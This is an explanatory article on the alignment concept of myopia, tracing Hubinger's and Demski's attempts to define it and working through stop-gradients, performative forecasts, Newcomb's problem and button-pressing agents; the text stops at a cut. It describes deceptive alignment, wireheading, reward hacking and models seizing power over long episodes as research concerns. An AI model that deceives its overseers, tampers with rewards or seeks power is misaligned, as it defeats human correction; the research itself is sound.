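# Defining AI safety concepts by examples before definitions

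## Myopia in alignment research and the request for a definition

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The field is young, and many of its concepts are still half-formed. Researchers have introduced some of them through triangulation by examples, in which they describe several different cases, ask the reader to find what the cases share, and leave the definition for later.

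Myopia is a well-documented case because a reader complained publicly that they couldn't tell what the word meant. It ordinarily means short-sightedness, but in alignment research it roughly means that a system does not optimise through some of the effects of its outputs, such as effects on later rewards. Researchers have written about myopia since 2019, designed training methods around it and tested language models for it, but they still have no agreed definition.

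### Why short-sightedness looked safe

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run the network, score its output, adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeat. In supervised learning, developers already have the right answers, and the score is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the system earns rewards for its actions instead of being compared with right answers, and training strengthens whatever led to more reward.

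Rewards arrive over time, so developers have to decide how much the later ones count. They usually do this with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and train the system to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. Suppose one action earns 1 now and nothing afterwards, while another earns nothing now and 10 on the next step. At γ = 0.9 the second action is worth 9, and training favours it. At γ = 0 it is worth nothing, and the system learns to take the 1. Training with γ at zero is the simplest thing that anyone in the field means by myopia.

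Much of the interest in myopic systems came from a worry about deceptive alignment, in which a system with a goal its developers did not intend behaves well during training so that they leave the goal in place. Once the developers can no longer correct it, the system acts on that goal.

In this kind of deception, a system gives up something now for a larger return later. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), argued that a myopic agent would never do this, since it has nothing to gain from cooperating now and defecting later. (Corrigibility is, roughly, a system's openness to correction by the people in charge of it.) Hubinger informally described a myopic agent as one that looks for the best answer to the single question it is asked, without considering long-term consequences.

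Hubinger gave a concrete example in the comments. Developers train a model to predict what a human will answer, and the human may consult the model first. A model that looked ahead might return a blank page whenever the human asked for help, because a human without help is easier to predict. A myopic model would have no incentive to do this. Hubinger and a co-author made a similar argument in *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021) about a system that imitates a human. They reasoned that with a discount rate of zero, the system would never imitate badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier.

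Hubinger did not think myopia was enough for safety by itself. He hoped it would remove one danger, and that developers could check for it by looking inside a model. They could not verify it from behaviour alone, because that would mean testing every possible input. The definition therefore matters in practice, because an overseer who inspects a model for myopia has to know what would count as finding it.

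Other researchers had doubts from the start. Alex Turner commented that myopia had "the wrong shape" and suggested penalising a system for gaining power instead. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a system with a horizon of one second would use up the world's resources in half a second if that helped it in the remaining half second. Demski also suspected there was something subtle about the meaning of "myopic" in Hubinger's replies, and wanted to think about it more.

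### The exchange under "Defining Myopia"

Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) appeared five weeks after Hubinger's post. By then Hubinger was using the term "myopia", Scott Garrabrant was using "stop-gradients", and Demski privately thought of "directionality". Demski took these to be names for one phenomenon and wrote that each suggests a different way researchers might eventually formalise it. The post ends with open questions and Demski's admission that its central concept is "probably confused", though Demski still thought it pointed at something real.

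*Defining Myopia* followed on 19 October 2019. In it, Demski tries one definition from game theory and another based on improvements a system passes up, but is satisfied with neither. A few months later, a reader left what they described as a kinda grumpy comment. They had no idea what Demski meant by myopia, and had searched the forum for a definition, only to find a post with exactly the right title that left them "even more confused about it by the end". If myopia was hard to define, they wanted Demski to say so and give a few short descriptions to help them "triangulate" it.

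Demski replied on 19 July 2020, apologising for the delay. Myopia, the reply explained, was a "focusing object". This is Demski's name for an idea that a researcher holds in view for study while treating every current definition of it as too hasty. The ones in *Defining Myopia* were too hasty as well. Demski had first used the new term "partial agency" precisely so that nobody would mistake the idea for one of its better-defined relatives. The nearest thing to an explanation was in the earlier post, which had tried to triangulate the idea with examples. Demski listed five:

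- **Stop-gradients:** an instruction in training that treats one route of influence as fixed, so that training does not adjust the system to exploit it.
- **Myopia in the computer-science sense:** "greedy" algorithms, which take the best next step without looking ahead.
- **Map/territory fit:** people should change their beliefs to fit the world, and not the world to fit their beliefs.
- **Goal/territory fit:** people should change the world to fit their goals, and not their goals to fit the world.
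- **Causal decision theory:** a theory of rational choice on which the chooser ignores some lines of influence.

These examples seem to have little in common. Two come from computing, two concern which side of a mismatch has to change, and one is a philosophical theory about choice. *Partial Agency* gives more examples, including a machine that does not interfere with its own off button.

The reader thanked Demski and said it helped to know that myopia was a focusing object, but still wanted a short summary on the forum's page for the topic, even a vague one along the lines of "this is a concept Abram was exploring that hasn't fully solidified yet". Someone else asked whether Demski had introduced the term, since the earliest use they could find was Hubinger's. The reader had assumed that Demski had, because his posts had the word in their titles and came up first in a search. Part of the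 trouble may have been that the search led the reader to a post about a broader idea, when Hubinger had already published a plain one-sentence description.

The topic page on LessWrong, the forum where this discussion took place, did get its summary. An earlier version repeated Hubinger's sentence about the single question almost word for word. The current text of *Myopia*, which an editor last revised in December 2024, describes short-sightedness in planning, with an agent that considers only immediate rewards as the extreme case. Both versions are about time, so someone who learned the term from either would immediately recognise a greedy algorithm as myopic, but would probably never guess that Demski's list included changing one's beliefs to fit the world.

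The same reader was still confused later. In a comment elsewhere on the forum, they said they did not know what myopia was supposed to mean in AI and were "still kinda waiting on a more succinct definition". The person they were answering had looked for a clear, canonical definition to link to, struggled to find one, and settled for the topic page. This person then found two definitions in older posts. Hubinger's describes how an agent decides, and the other describes how developers train one. A third participant offered another account, in which a myopic system does only "local work", like someone who answers "four" to "two times two" because four is correct, without working out what would follow from saying "five". The three accounts may not describe the same systems.

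Demski had still not settled on a definition six years after the first posts. *Myopia Mythology* (2025) describes myopia as "a cluster of things which we're trying to form into a research program".

Other researchers already use myopia in their methods. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The method is meant to address multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps to collect reward without doing what its developers wanted. MONA optimises each action against a human's judgement of whether that action is good, so the foresight comes from the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) uses myopic optimisation as one step in a formal recipe for making an agent's goal corrigible. The agent may reject updates to its goal without penalty. The new goal then has it myopically choose whichever action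 would score best on the assumption that it will reject the updates, but without actually rejecting them. Neither project needed Demski's cluster to be settled first, because a training method needs only a sense of the word that its designers can implement.

### Three ways to explain a term

The reader wanted a definition and Demski offered examples. Philosophers have long distinguished between these, and they also distinguish between definitions with different jobs.

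A textbook definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if everything the term applies to meets it, and sufficient if the term applies to everything that meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition descriptive if it is meant to capture a term already in use, and a counterexample counts against such a definition. The entry distinguishes actual counterexamples from merely possible ones. As a definition of George Washington, "the first President of the United States" has no actual counterexample, but it has possible ones, because somebody else could have held the office first. A definition of myopia should have no possible counterexamples either, because alignment researchers mostly argue about systems that nobody has built yet.

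Stipulation is much easier. An author announces what a word will mean and owes nothing to earlier usage. The encyclopedia's example is "raimex", an invented word for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Nobody can object that raimexes are not really rational. The definition about training that turned up in the later thread works like this. It comes from Richard Ngo's *Arguments against myopic training*, in which Ngo simply declares that a myopic reinforcement learner is one trained to maximise the reward on the next timestep. One can complain that this is not the interesting notion, but one cannot complain that it is false. (Rudolf Carnap's "explication" lies between description and stipulation. It respects some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest.)

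The remaining way is to use examples. The simplest form is ostensive definition, or definition by pointing, as in "let this dog be called Freddie". Pointing depends heavily on the situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "the insect on that branch" can pick out one insect even if the branch has dozens, if the speaker can see only one. Pointing can also let a language express something that no combination of its existing words could. According to the same entry, philosophers' understanding of ostensive definitions is still rudimentary.

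The field has no words for the phenomenon Demski wants to describe, so examples are attractive because they can add new vocabulary. But nobody can point at myopia the way they can point at a dog. Each item on the list is an abstract idea with dozens of features, and the reader has to work out which feature matters. Triangulation therefore needs several cases that differ from one another. The method rests on the claim that the cases will together convey an idea nobody can yet state, and leave it open to revision in a way an early definition would not.

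Defining a concept by examples works only if the examples have something in common and different readers find the same thing in them. Neither is guaranteed, so the method's value depends on when it clarifies research and when it hides disagreement.

In the comments on *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai responded to the suggestion that myopia and directionality are the same thing by describing a system that could be myopic without being directional. A network might leave future questions alone, as a myopic system should, but still learn to overwrite the place in computer memory that holds its current loss, which would change the world to fit its answer. Demski agreed that the two notions were not equivalent. The examples were useful here without a definition because they gave a critic something specific to test.

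The other thread, under Hubinger's post, is less encouraging. Dai asked what "act-based corrigibility" meant. Hubinger had no definition that felt satisfactory, but thought there was "something real" in the cluster. It became clear only in a separate conversation that Hubinger was using the phrase both for a way of building a system and for the property the resulting system would have. Dai thought this usage would probably confuse people. Dai later reported having grown used to Hubinger's meaning and starting to forget why it had seemed confusing. Dai attributed this to the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how clear one's meaning is to others.

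## The five examples of myopia worked through

Each item on Demski's list is shorthand for a longer argument in *Partial Agency*. A system's choice can usually affect its score by more than one route. For example, a poker player's bet changes the size of the pot, but it also lets the other players learn something about how that player bets. In each of Demski's examples, a system optimises through one route and ignores another.

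### Greedy algorithms

The greedy algorithm is the most familiar case. Suppose a program has to pay out 6 cents in as few coins as possible, and the coins are worth 1, 3 and 4. A greedy program takes the largest coin that fits, which is the 4, and then needs two 1s. It pays out three coins when two 3s would do. The program chooses each coin by how much it reduces the amount still owed, without checking how that coin limits later choices.

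In training with rewards, setting γ to zero produces the same behaviour. *Defining Myopia* calls this "absolute" myopia to distinguish it from the larger cluster. The post also points out that failing to look ahead is different from failing to remember. A program that predicts the next item in a sequence may use everything it has seen so far and still be myopic, if it aims only to get that item right.

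### Stop-gradients and the forecaster

Training software adjusts a neural network by computing a gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Normally the gradient accounts for every path by which a weight affects the loss. A stop-gradient makes the software treat one quantity as a constant, fixed at its current value. The training scheme in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), for example, stops the gradient of the loss at one position in a text from reaching the model's computations at earlier positions.

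A stop-gradient makes a visible difference when a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analysed forecasts of this kind, which researchers call performative. With numbers filled in, their simplest set-up can be worked by hand. A forecaster announces a probability p that some event will happen. People react to the announcement, and the event then happens with probability

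q = 0.2 + 0.4p

An announcement of 0 gives the event a 20% chance, and an announcement of 1 gives it a 60% chance. The forecaster's loss is the squared error, also known as the Brier score, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. On average this comes to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Here (p − q)² is the inaccuracy of the announcement, and q(1 − q) is the loss that remains even for a perfectly accurate forecaster. This second term is largest for a fair coin toss and shrinks as the event becomes more certain either way. If the forecaster had no effect on q, they could control only the inaccuracy, and they would do best to announce what they believed. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

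But this forecaster does affect q. A small increase in p changes the loss at a rate of

2(p − q) + 0.4(1 − 2p)

The term 2(p − q) comes from changing the announcement while the chance of the event stays fixed. The term 0.4(1 − 2p) comes from using the announcement to change the chance of the event. A stop-gradient on q removes the second term.

Training then moves p towards q until the two are equal. If the forecaster announces 50%, the event happens 40% of the time. If they switch to 40%, it happens 36% of the time, and if they switch to 36%, it happens 34.4% of the time. The announced and actual probabilities are equal at one third. Without the stop-gradient, the whole expression simplifies to 0.4p. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so training lowers p to zero.

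| | Announced p | Actual q | (p − q)² | q(1 − q) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient on q | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Optimising through q as well | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Optimising through both routes gives a lower loss but a false forecast. The forecaster announces a probability of zero for an event that then happens one time in five. This error adds 0.04 to the loss, but the announcement also makes the event easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than 0.04.

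Changing the scoring rule only partly solves the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect the outcome), there are situations where an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only accurate one. For events with two possible outcomes, they could design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, but these rules penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than the same errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this in general.

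### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The forecast of one third is accurate, but it helps to bring about the probability it states. Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* uses a looser definition, under which a prophecy only has to make itself more likely. An announcement of 90% could count as self-fulfilling by this definition, since it raises the chance of the event to 56%, but it would still be far too high.

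There can also be several forecasts that would each be accurate if published. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues give a numerical version in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under their assumptions about how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out to be accurate.

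A stop-gradient does not select the best of these. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts anywhere below 60% drifts to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, still consider this safer than letting the forecaster also optimise through its readers' reaction, because the forecaster reports its real beliefs and does not pick the outcome to suit a goal of its own. Optimising through the reaction is certainly worse in this example. Under squared error, the forecaster would do best by announcing a bank run as certain, which would cause one about 95% of the time. But a forecaster with the stop-gradient may also cause a bank run, because it still has all of its influence over its readers even though it has no incentive to steer them.

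Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, officials order social distancing and there are few infections. Otherwise they do nothing and there are many. Any forecast is therefore wrong, and training with a stop-gradient would have no accurate forecast to converge to. The paper proposes forecasting infections with and without distancing separately. Announcing these forecasts can still affect what officials decide, but not how many infections follow from a given decision, so both forecasts can be accurate.

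Even then, the usual scoring rules may not produce honest forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* explains that an adviser rewarded for accuracy has a reason to push people towards whichever action has the most predictable results. It proposes having several advisers compete for a fixed total score, which removes the incentive to influence the decision. A stop-gradient is therefore only one way to deal with an unwanted route. Designers can also close the route, as the separate Covid forecasts do, or remove the incentive to use it.

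### Changing beliefs and changing the world

The forecaster with a stop-gradient also illustrates Demski's example of fitting beliefs to the world. It uses evidence to move p toward q without trying to change q to fit its forecast, because it ignores how its announced belief affects the world.

Demski calls this directionality. He was puzzled that a measure of mismatch has no direction built into it. If a map shows a bridge where there is none, someone could make the map and the territory agree by redrawing the map or by building a bridge. We expect a mapmaker to redraw the map, but a formula for the distance between map and territory doesn't include that expectation, so it has to come from something else.

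Demski answers that ordinary supervised learning tends to supply it. Consider a program that forecasts traffic every day. Suppose a slightly wrong forecast today would send drivers onto one road and make tomorrow's jam very easy to predict. Today's bad forecast raises the loss, so training weakens the parts of the network that produced it. Tomorrow's good forecast lowers the loss, so training strengthens the parts that produced that one, which may have had nothing to do with the manipulation. Demski compares these parts to parasites because they benefit from the easier question without being penalized for the bad forecast that made it easy. Over time they displace the parts that manipulate.

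Demski acknowledged a gap in the argument. If the same parts of the network both set up the manipulation and exploit it, they may gain more than they lose. He thought this situation was fragile but did not rule it out. Reinforcement learning offers less protection because it is designed to credit earlier actions for later rewards.

Oesterheld and colleagues later made part of this idea more precise. When developers train a forecaster on outcomes as they occur, each adjustment treats the outcome as given and changes only the forecast. On average, this has the same effect as a stop-gradient on q, without anyone adding one. They also describe how this can fail when developers try many learning algorithms and keep the one with the best total score. This selection favours algorithms that exploit their influence on events, even if each adjustment ignores that influence.

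Fitting the world to goals is the reverse of fitting beliefs to the world. A person who wants to run a marathon but isn't fit enough could train or stop wanting to run it. Either would remove the mismatch between the goal and the world. Agents are supposed to act to change the world, and to ignore how their actions could change their own goals. Demski connects this with wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal or goals and gets a better score without improving anything else.

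### Being predictable

*Partial Agency* also has an example from game theory, which is not among the later five but helps explain them. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the other players kept theirs. Demski observes that a player's strategy affects the payoff both through the player's own moves and through the moves of the others, who know the strategy and respond to it. The equilibrium player optimises the first effect and ignores the second.

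In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve they get 0, and if they crash they get −10. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each goes straight 10% of the time and gets −0.1 on average. Neither can gain by changing, as long as the other still goes straight 10% of the time.

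But suppose one driver becomes known for going straight 11% of the time. The other driver's best response is now always to swerve, and the first driver's average payoff rises from −0.1 to 0.11. A reputation for always going straight would raise it further. A player who holds the opponent's strategy fixed overlooks this gain, just as a forecaster who holds q fixed overlooks the gain from announcing 0.

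Causal decision theory leads to a similar blind spot in Newcomb's problem. A predictor has already studied the chooser and filled two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the chooser to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The chooser may take the closed box alone or both boxes.

Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that philosophers developed causal decision theory because an act can be correlated with something it does not cause. The chooser cannot now change what is in the closed box. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever it holds, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, recommends the act that would be the best news. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth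 $101,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser who follows causal decision theory considers only what their choice causes, and ignores its connection to the earlier prediction. Defenders of the theory would deny that the choice can influence anything through that connection, so on their view the chooser ignores nothing they could use.

Another of Demski's examples in *Defining Myopia* connects the problem to time. An agent faces a series of Newcomb problems, spaced so far apart that it cares little about its reputation in the next one. Each time, it wants to take both boxes, but it would prefer its future self to take one box and would commit its future self to that choice if it could. It therefore acts against its own plans, much as a short-sighted person does, even if the way it discounts future rewards is otherwise consistent.

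Treutlein and Hudson show how stop-gradients, Nash equilibria and causal decision theory can all lead to the same forecasts. They split the forecaster into two players. One chooses p to get the best score given q, and the other keeps q in line with the effects of p. The Nash equilibria of this game are exactly the accurate forecasts that a stop-gradient leads to. A forecaster that follows causal decision theory also makes these forecasts if it believes that its choice of p affects the event only "acausally", as the choice in Newcomb's problem affects the boxes. The newspaper's AI could not believe this, because its readers react to what it prints. A causal decision theorist in its place would have good reason to announce the bank run.

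### What the examples share

The five examples share a pattern. Something the system controls affects its score both directly and through another quantity, which the system treats as constant when it chooses. Demski calls the two routes a "legitimate" and an "illegitimate" channel, but the pattern does not determine which is which. The system has to hold the world fixed when the world doesn't match its beliefs, but change the world when it doesn't match its goals.

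| Example | Is the ignored effect in the future? | Is the ignored route causal? | Which side of a mismatch changes? | Learning or decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradients | Sometimes | Usually | Depends on where the stop is | Learning |
| Greedy algorithms | Yes | Yes | No mismatch involved | Decision |
| Fitting beliefs to the world | Often | Yes | Beliefs | Learning |
| Fitting the world to goals | Often | Yes | The world | Decision |
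| Causal decision theory | No, in Newcomb's problem | No | No mismatch involved | Decision |

No column in the table has the same answer for all five examples. Time, which gave myopia its name, is essential only to greedy algorithms. The forecaster who announces 0 is not planning ahead, since the false forecast lowers the loss on that same forecast. *Defining Myopia* accepts that absolute myopia does not rule out this behavior. Causal decision theory is the only example in which the ignored route is not causal.

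Fitting the world to goals is probably the example least like the others. In the other cases, the system does worse by ignoring a route. The greedy program pays out an extra coin, the forecaster gets a loss of 0.222 when it could have had 0.20, and people who take both boxes usually don't get the million. But someone who wants to run a marathon gets no closer to running one by losing the desire. Judged by their current goal, the ignored route is worthless, so they lose nothing by ignoring it. The example fits the pattern better if the system's real measure of success is a number in a reward register, because tampering with the register would then raise its score. Whether the example belongs on the list therefore depends on what we take the system to be optimising.

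Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a related objection to the example about beliefs. In a comment on *Partial Agency*, Shah wrote that it "seems like a different thing", because nobody wants to minimise the gap between beliefs and reality. People want accurate beliefs for the sake of other goals, and Shah thought the distinction between means and ends explained the case better than Demski's distinction did. Demski agreed that accuracy is usually a means, but replied that people still have to pursue it somehow, and they do so by changing their beliefs rather than the world. He added that in machine learning, prediction is effectively the end goal, because designers build it into the training. The reply works for the forecaster, whose loss does measure the gap, but it is less convincing for people, who would gain nothing from making the world match their mistakes.

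### Partial and full agency

Demski called the general pattern "partial agency". A partial agent optimises through some of the routes open to it, and a full agent would optimise through all of them. *Myopia Mythology* places agents on a scale, with full agents at the top and merely far-sighted ones below them. Far-sighted agents cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where betrayal invites retaliation, but betray their partner if they play only once. Full agents also consider how their way of reasoning is connected with other agents' choices.

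In *Partial Agency*, Demski set aside his long-held assumption that agents would tend towards full agency, partly because partial agency seemed to be everywhere and partly because it seemed to be exactly what one would want for beliefs. He had assumed this because using more routes usually gets an agent more of what it wants. If the assumption were right, attempts to engineer partial agents for safety would be working against a powerful pressure.

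This left him with what he called the partial agency paradox: if ignoring a route makes an optimiser do worse, why doesn't a more complete optimiser outcompete it? His tentative answer was that a learner has to try roughly the same thing many times and get feedback, which divides its experience into episodes and makes effects across episodes hard to learn from. Natural selection shows something similar. Demski noted in the comments that a gene can spread by reducing its rivals' reproduction just as well as by increasing its own, even if the species shrinks as a result.

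Shah proposed the simpler explanation that learning algorithms usually assume their data points are independent and so cannot represent one answer's effect on the next question. Demski first welcomed this idea but later decided it was not the real explanation. He argued that some prediction methods make no such assumption and still do not learn to manipulate their data, because a rival hypothesis can benefit from the manipulation without sacrificing anything to produce it.

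Demski presented the series of posts that grew out of this as an attempt to "disassemble my concept of agency", and he was not confident about the pieces. He called partial agency "probably confused" because the division into partial and full was very crude, and because it made little sense to call an agent partial for refusing to wirehead. He thought it might even be odd to call a myopic agent partial, since caring only about the near future could be a preference about time. These doubts affect two of the five examples, including the one that gave the cluster its name. He also left open whether short-sightedness could cover every case, or whether a good account would have to state which routes of influence a system ignores.

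## Definitions of myopia and the cases each one misses

Researchers have proposed several definitions of myopia since 2019, and Demski's five examples are a way to test them. Each example has an opposite, and a definition that captured Demski's whole cluster would separate every pair. The forecaster that announces one third contrasts with the one that announces zero, and the greedy program with one that looks ahead. One mapmaker redraws the map, while another builds the missing bridge. One would-be runner trains for the marathon, while another gives up wanting to run it. In Newcomb's problem, one chooser takes both boxes, while another takes only the closed one.

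### The single question

Hubinger, posting as evhub, informally described a myopic agent as one that considers only how best to answer the single question it is given. This description separates the greedy program from the planner, as long as each coin counts as a separate question. For the forecasters, the result depends on what "best" means. The forecaster should announce one third if the best answer is the most accurate one, but zero if it is the one with the lowest loss. Both choosers in Newcomb's problem are also answering a single question, and the runner who trains for months is clearly making a long-term plan.

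Hubinger suggested implementing the idea with a stop-gradient that prevents optimisation outside the question's "domain". Designers would then have to decide what the domain includes, in particular whether it includes readers' reactions to a forecast. Hubinger also noted that an agent that respects the limit might search for a policy and find one that does not, so the agent would need to impose the same limit on every policy it produces.

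Later authors replaced the question with the training episode, a stretch of activity that training scores as a unit. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) calls a model episodically myopic if it cares only about what happens in the current episode. Its running example is a stamp-collecting AI that gets its reward at the end of each day, so it should care only about that day's stamps. The post calls a system "consequence-blind" if it does not care what its predictions bring about. A forecaster that announces zero can be episodically myopic without being consequence-blind, so having two terms removes the need to argue about whether it is "really" myopic.

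It can still be hard to tell where an episode ends. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward with the current one. If a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for finding mistakes in its own work, those are two episodes, even in one transcript. A model that cared only about the current episode would then have no reason to hide its earlier mistakes. Several transcripts can also share one reward and form a single episode. An episode's length matters for safety because a system that regards its whole deployment as one episode has much more time to seize power than one whose episode ends after a single task.

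### Weights on rewards

In *Defining Myopia*, Demski tried to be more exact. Suppose a system makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards, and let

f_n(i)

be the weight that decision n gives to reward i. If all the decisions are working towards the same thing, one list of weights f(i) will do for all of them, without the n. Demski proposed calling a system myopic when no such list exists.

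Ordinary discounting does have a single list of weights that works for every decision, which is 1, γ, γ² and so on. Decision 1 gives reward 3 a weight of γ², while decision 2 gives it a weight of γ. This difference doesn't change any choice, because decision 2 multiplies the weight of every remaining reward by the same amount, 1/γ.

Absolute myopia, where only the next reward counts, is different. Reward 2 has no weight in decision 1 and full weight in decision 2. Multiplying zero by any number still gives zero, so the two decisions can't share a list of weights.

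The definition also classifies some systems in surprising ways. Suppose a system divides each reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 0, it prefers 15 on day 11 to 10 on day 10, because 15/12 is 1.25 and 10/11 is about 0.91. On day 10, it prefers the 10, because the 15 is now worth only 7.5. This system is myopic on Demski's definition, although it gives some weight to rewards centuries away. A system with γ at 0.01 prefers 1 now to 99 on the next step, yet it is not myopic, because its preferences never reverse as time passes. *Partial Agency*, an earlier work by Demski, had used steep discounting to illustrate myopia.

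Demski was more concerned about forecasts, because the weights don't stop an absolutely myopic forecaster from choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts by how well they score. The newspaper's three accurate forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, have expected losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster would avoid 60% and have no preference between a small chance of a bank run and a large one. The definition also misses the agent in Demski's series of Newcomb problems, because that agent's weights can be perfectly consistent.

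Demski still saw an advantage in this approach because it describes what a myopic agent is trying to do. But the weights do not fully determine the agent's behaviour. Demski pointed out that the separate decisions must not bargain with one another, or they would start to act as if they shared one list of weights and the myopia would disappear.

### The button

Such bargains might require little. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Hubinger and Mark Xu study them using the simplest possible weights. They call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it gives no weight to anything after the current time step.

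In Xu and Hubinger's test, an agent can press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. Leaving it alone stands in for deception, because the agent gives up reward now to get more later. They therefore want agents that reliably press the button.

An agent that gives no weight to later steps should press, since it gets the +1 and its successor gets the −10. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9 because its predecessor also pressed, whereas if no agent presses, each gets 0. Suppose an agent could agree with its predecessor to leave the button alone if and only if the predecessor did. The agent would gain 9 in its own time step, so it would have a reason to accept even though it does not care about the future.

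The predecessor has already acted, so the two cannot negotiate. But an agent that decides not to press has evidence that its predecessor, which reasons in nearly the same way, also didn't press. Cooperation based on this similarity is called superrationality.

The situation resembles Newcomb's problem, with the predecessor's choice in place of the prediction. A causal decision theorist presses the button, because pressing adds 1 whatever the predecessor did. An evidential decision theorist treats its own choice as evidence of what the predecessor did. It leaves the button alone if doing so makes the −10 more than 10 percentage points less likely, because the expected saving is then greater than the 1 it gives up. Even a fairly weak correlation between the agents can therefore be enough to stop it from pressing.

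*Non-myopia stories* applies the argument to the stamp collector. Today's collector reasons that if it prepares more stamps for tomorrow, yesterday's collector probably prepared more for today. Only the first collector gains nothing, and even that one might take part if it thinks it may have had predecessors. An ordinary trade could have a similar effect. If someone offered the AI stamps today in return for money tomorrow, the AI would have a reason to make sure the money arrives.

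The same post gives a reason to doubt that deals between time steps would survive training. Training weakens a deal that reduces the system's current reward. The exceptions are deals made after training has ended and deals that happen to increase the training reward, perhaps by making the system deceptive.

Xu and Hubinger also found a problem that involves no deals. They change the button so that the −10 goes to every agent after time step 1,000, and suppose that the agent is unsure which step it is in. If p is the probability that it is past step 1,000, pressing is worth

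1 − 10p

This is negative when p is above 10%. An agent that is equally likely to be at any of the first 1,100 steps puts p at about 9% and presses the button. If it is equally likely to be at any of the first 1,200, p is about 17% and it doesn't press. In both cases it cares only about its own step. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment could be in a similar position, and might behave well because of a payoff it would get only if it were in deployment.

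A single round of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect. Alice and Bob each get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that their actions are swapped before the payoffs, defecting against a cooperator is worth only 0.5 on average, less than the 1 from cooperating. Cooperating with a defector is also worth 0.5 on average, more than the −1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so two completely selfish players will both cooperate.

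Xu and Hubinger concluded that giving no weight to the future was not enough, and that a myopic agent might also need a "dumb decision theory". They treat this as a separate kind of myopia, which concerns how an agent reasons about its choices rather than how much it cares about the future. Such an agent would defect against copies of itself, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, refuse to make deals across time and never doubt who it is. A commenter objected that the last requirement was too loose, because an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation.

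### Refusing improvements

Demski's other attempt in *Defining Myopia* defines a myopic agent as one that refuses some Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement here is a change that increases the reward at one or more times without decreasing it at any other time.

For example, suppose the system that changes its mind on day 10 starts with a promise of 10 on that day. On day 0 it would pay a fee of 0.1 to swap this for 15 on day 11, and on day 10 it would pay another 0.1 to swap back. It ends up with the same 10 after paying two fees. Without the swaps, it would have been better off on days 0 and 10 and no worse off on any other day.

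The definition also covers the forecasters. The one that announces one third counts as myopic because it could get a lower loss by announcing zero.

This definition does not count an agent that always presses the button as myopic, although Xu and Hubinger wanted a myopic agent to do exactly that. No other pattern, including nobody pressing, is a Pareto improvement over everyone pressing. The first agent can keep its +1 only by pressing, which leaves the second with −9 at best. The second gets −9 only by pressing too, and the same applies to every agent after it. An ordinary discounter with γ below 0.1 would also press, because it values the later loss at less than 1.

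Greedy algorithms cause a similar problem. The greedy program pays out 6 cents as 4, 1 and 1. If it loses a point for every coin, it could save a point by paying 3 and 3 instead. But if its reward at each step is the amount it pays, switching to 3 and 3 would lower the reward at the first step, so the greedy program has not refused a Pareto improvement.

Demski objected that the definition describes only what a myopic agent fails to do, not what it is trying to do instead. The definition would also apply to an agent that overlooks an improvement by mistake, although Demski didn't want myopia to mean only limited intelligence.

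The definition led to a conjecture that no learning system can be set up so that it eventually takes every Pareto improvement. Demski compared this with the design of markets and voting rules, where many results show that designers cannot have everything they want. But he also thought the conjecture might be false, because agents often have an incentive to modify themselves to become more consistent.

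### Goals about outputs

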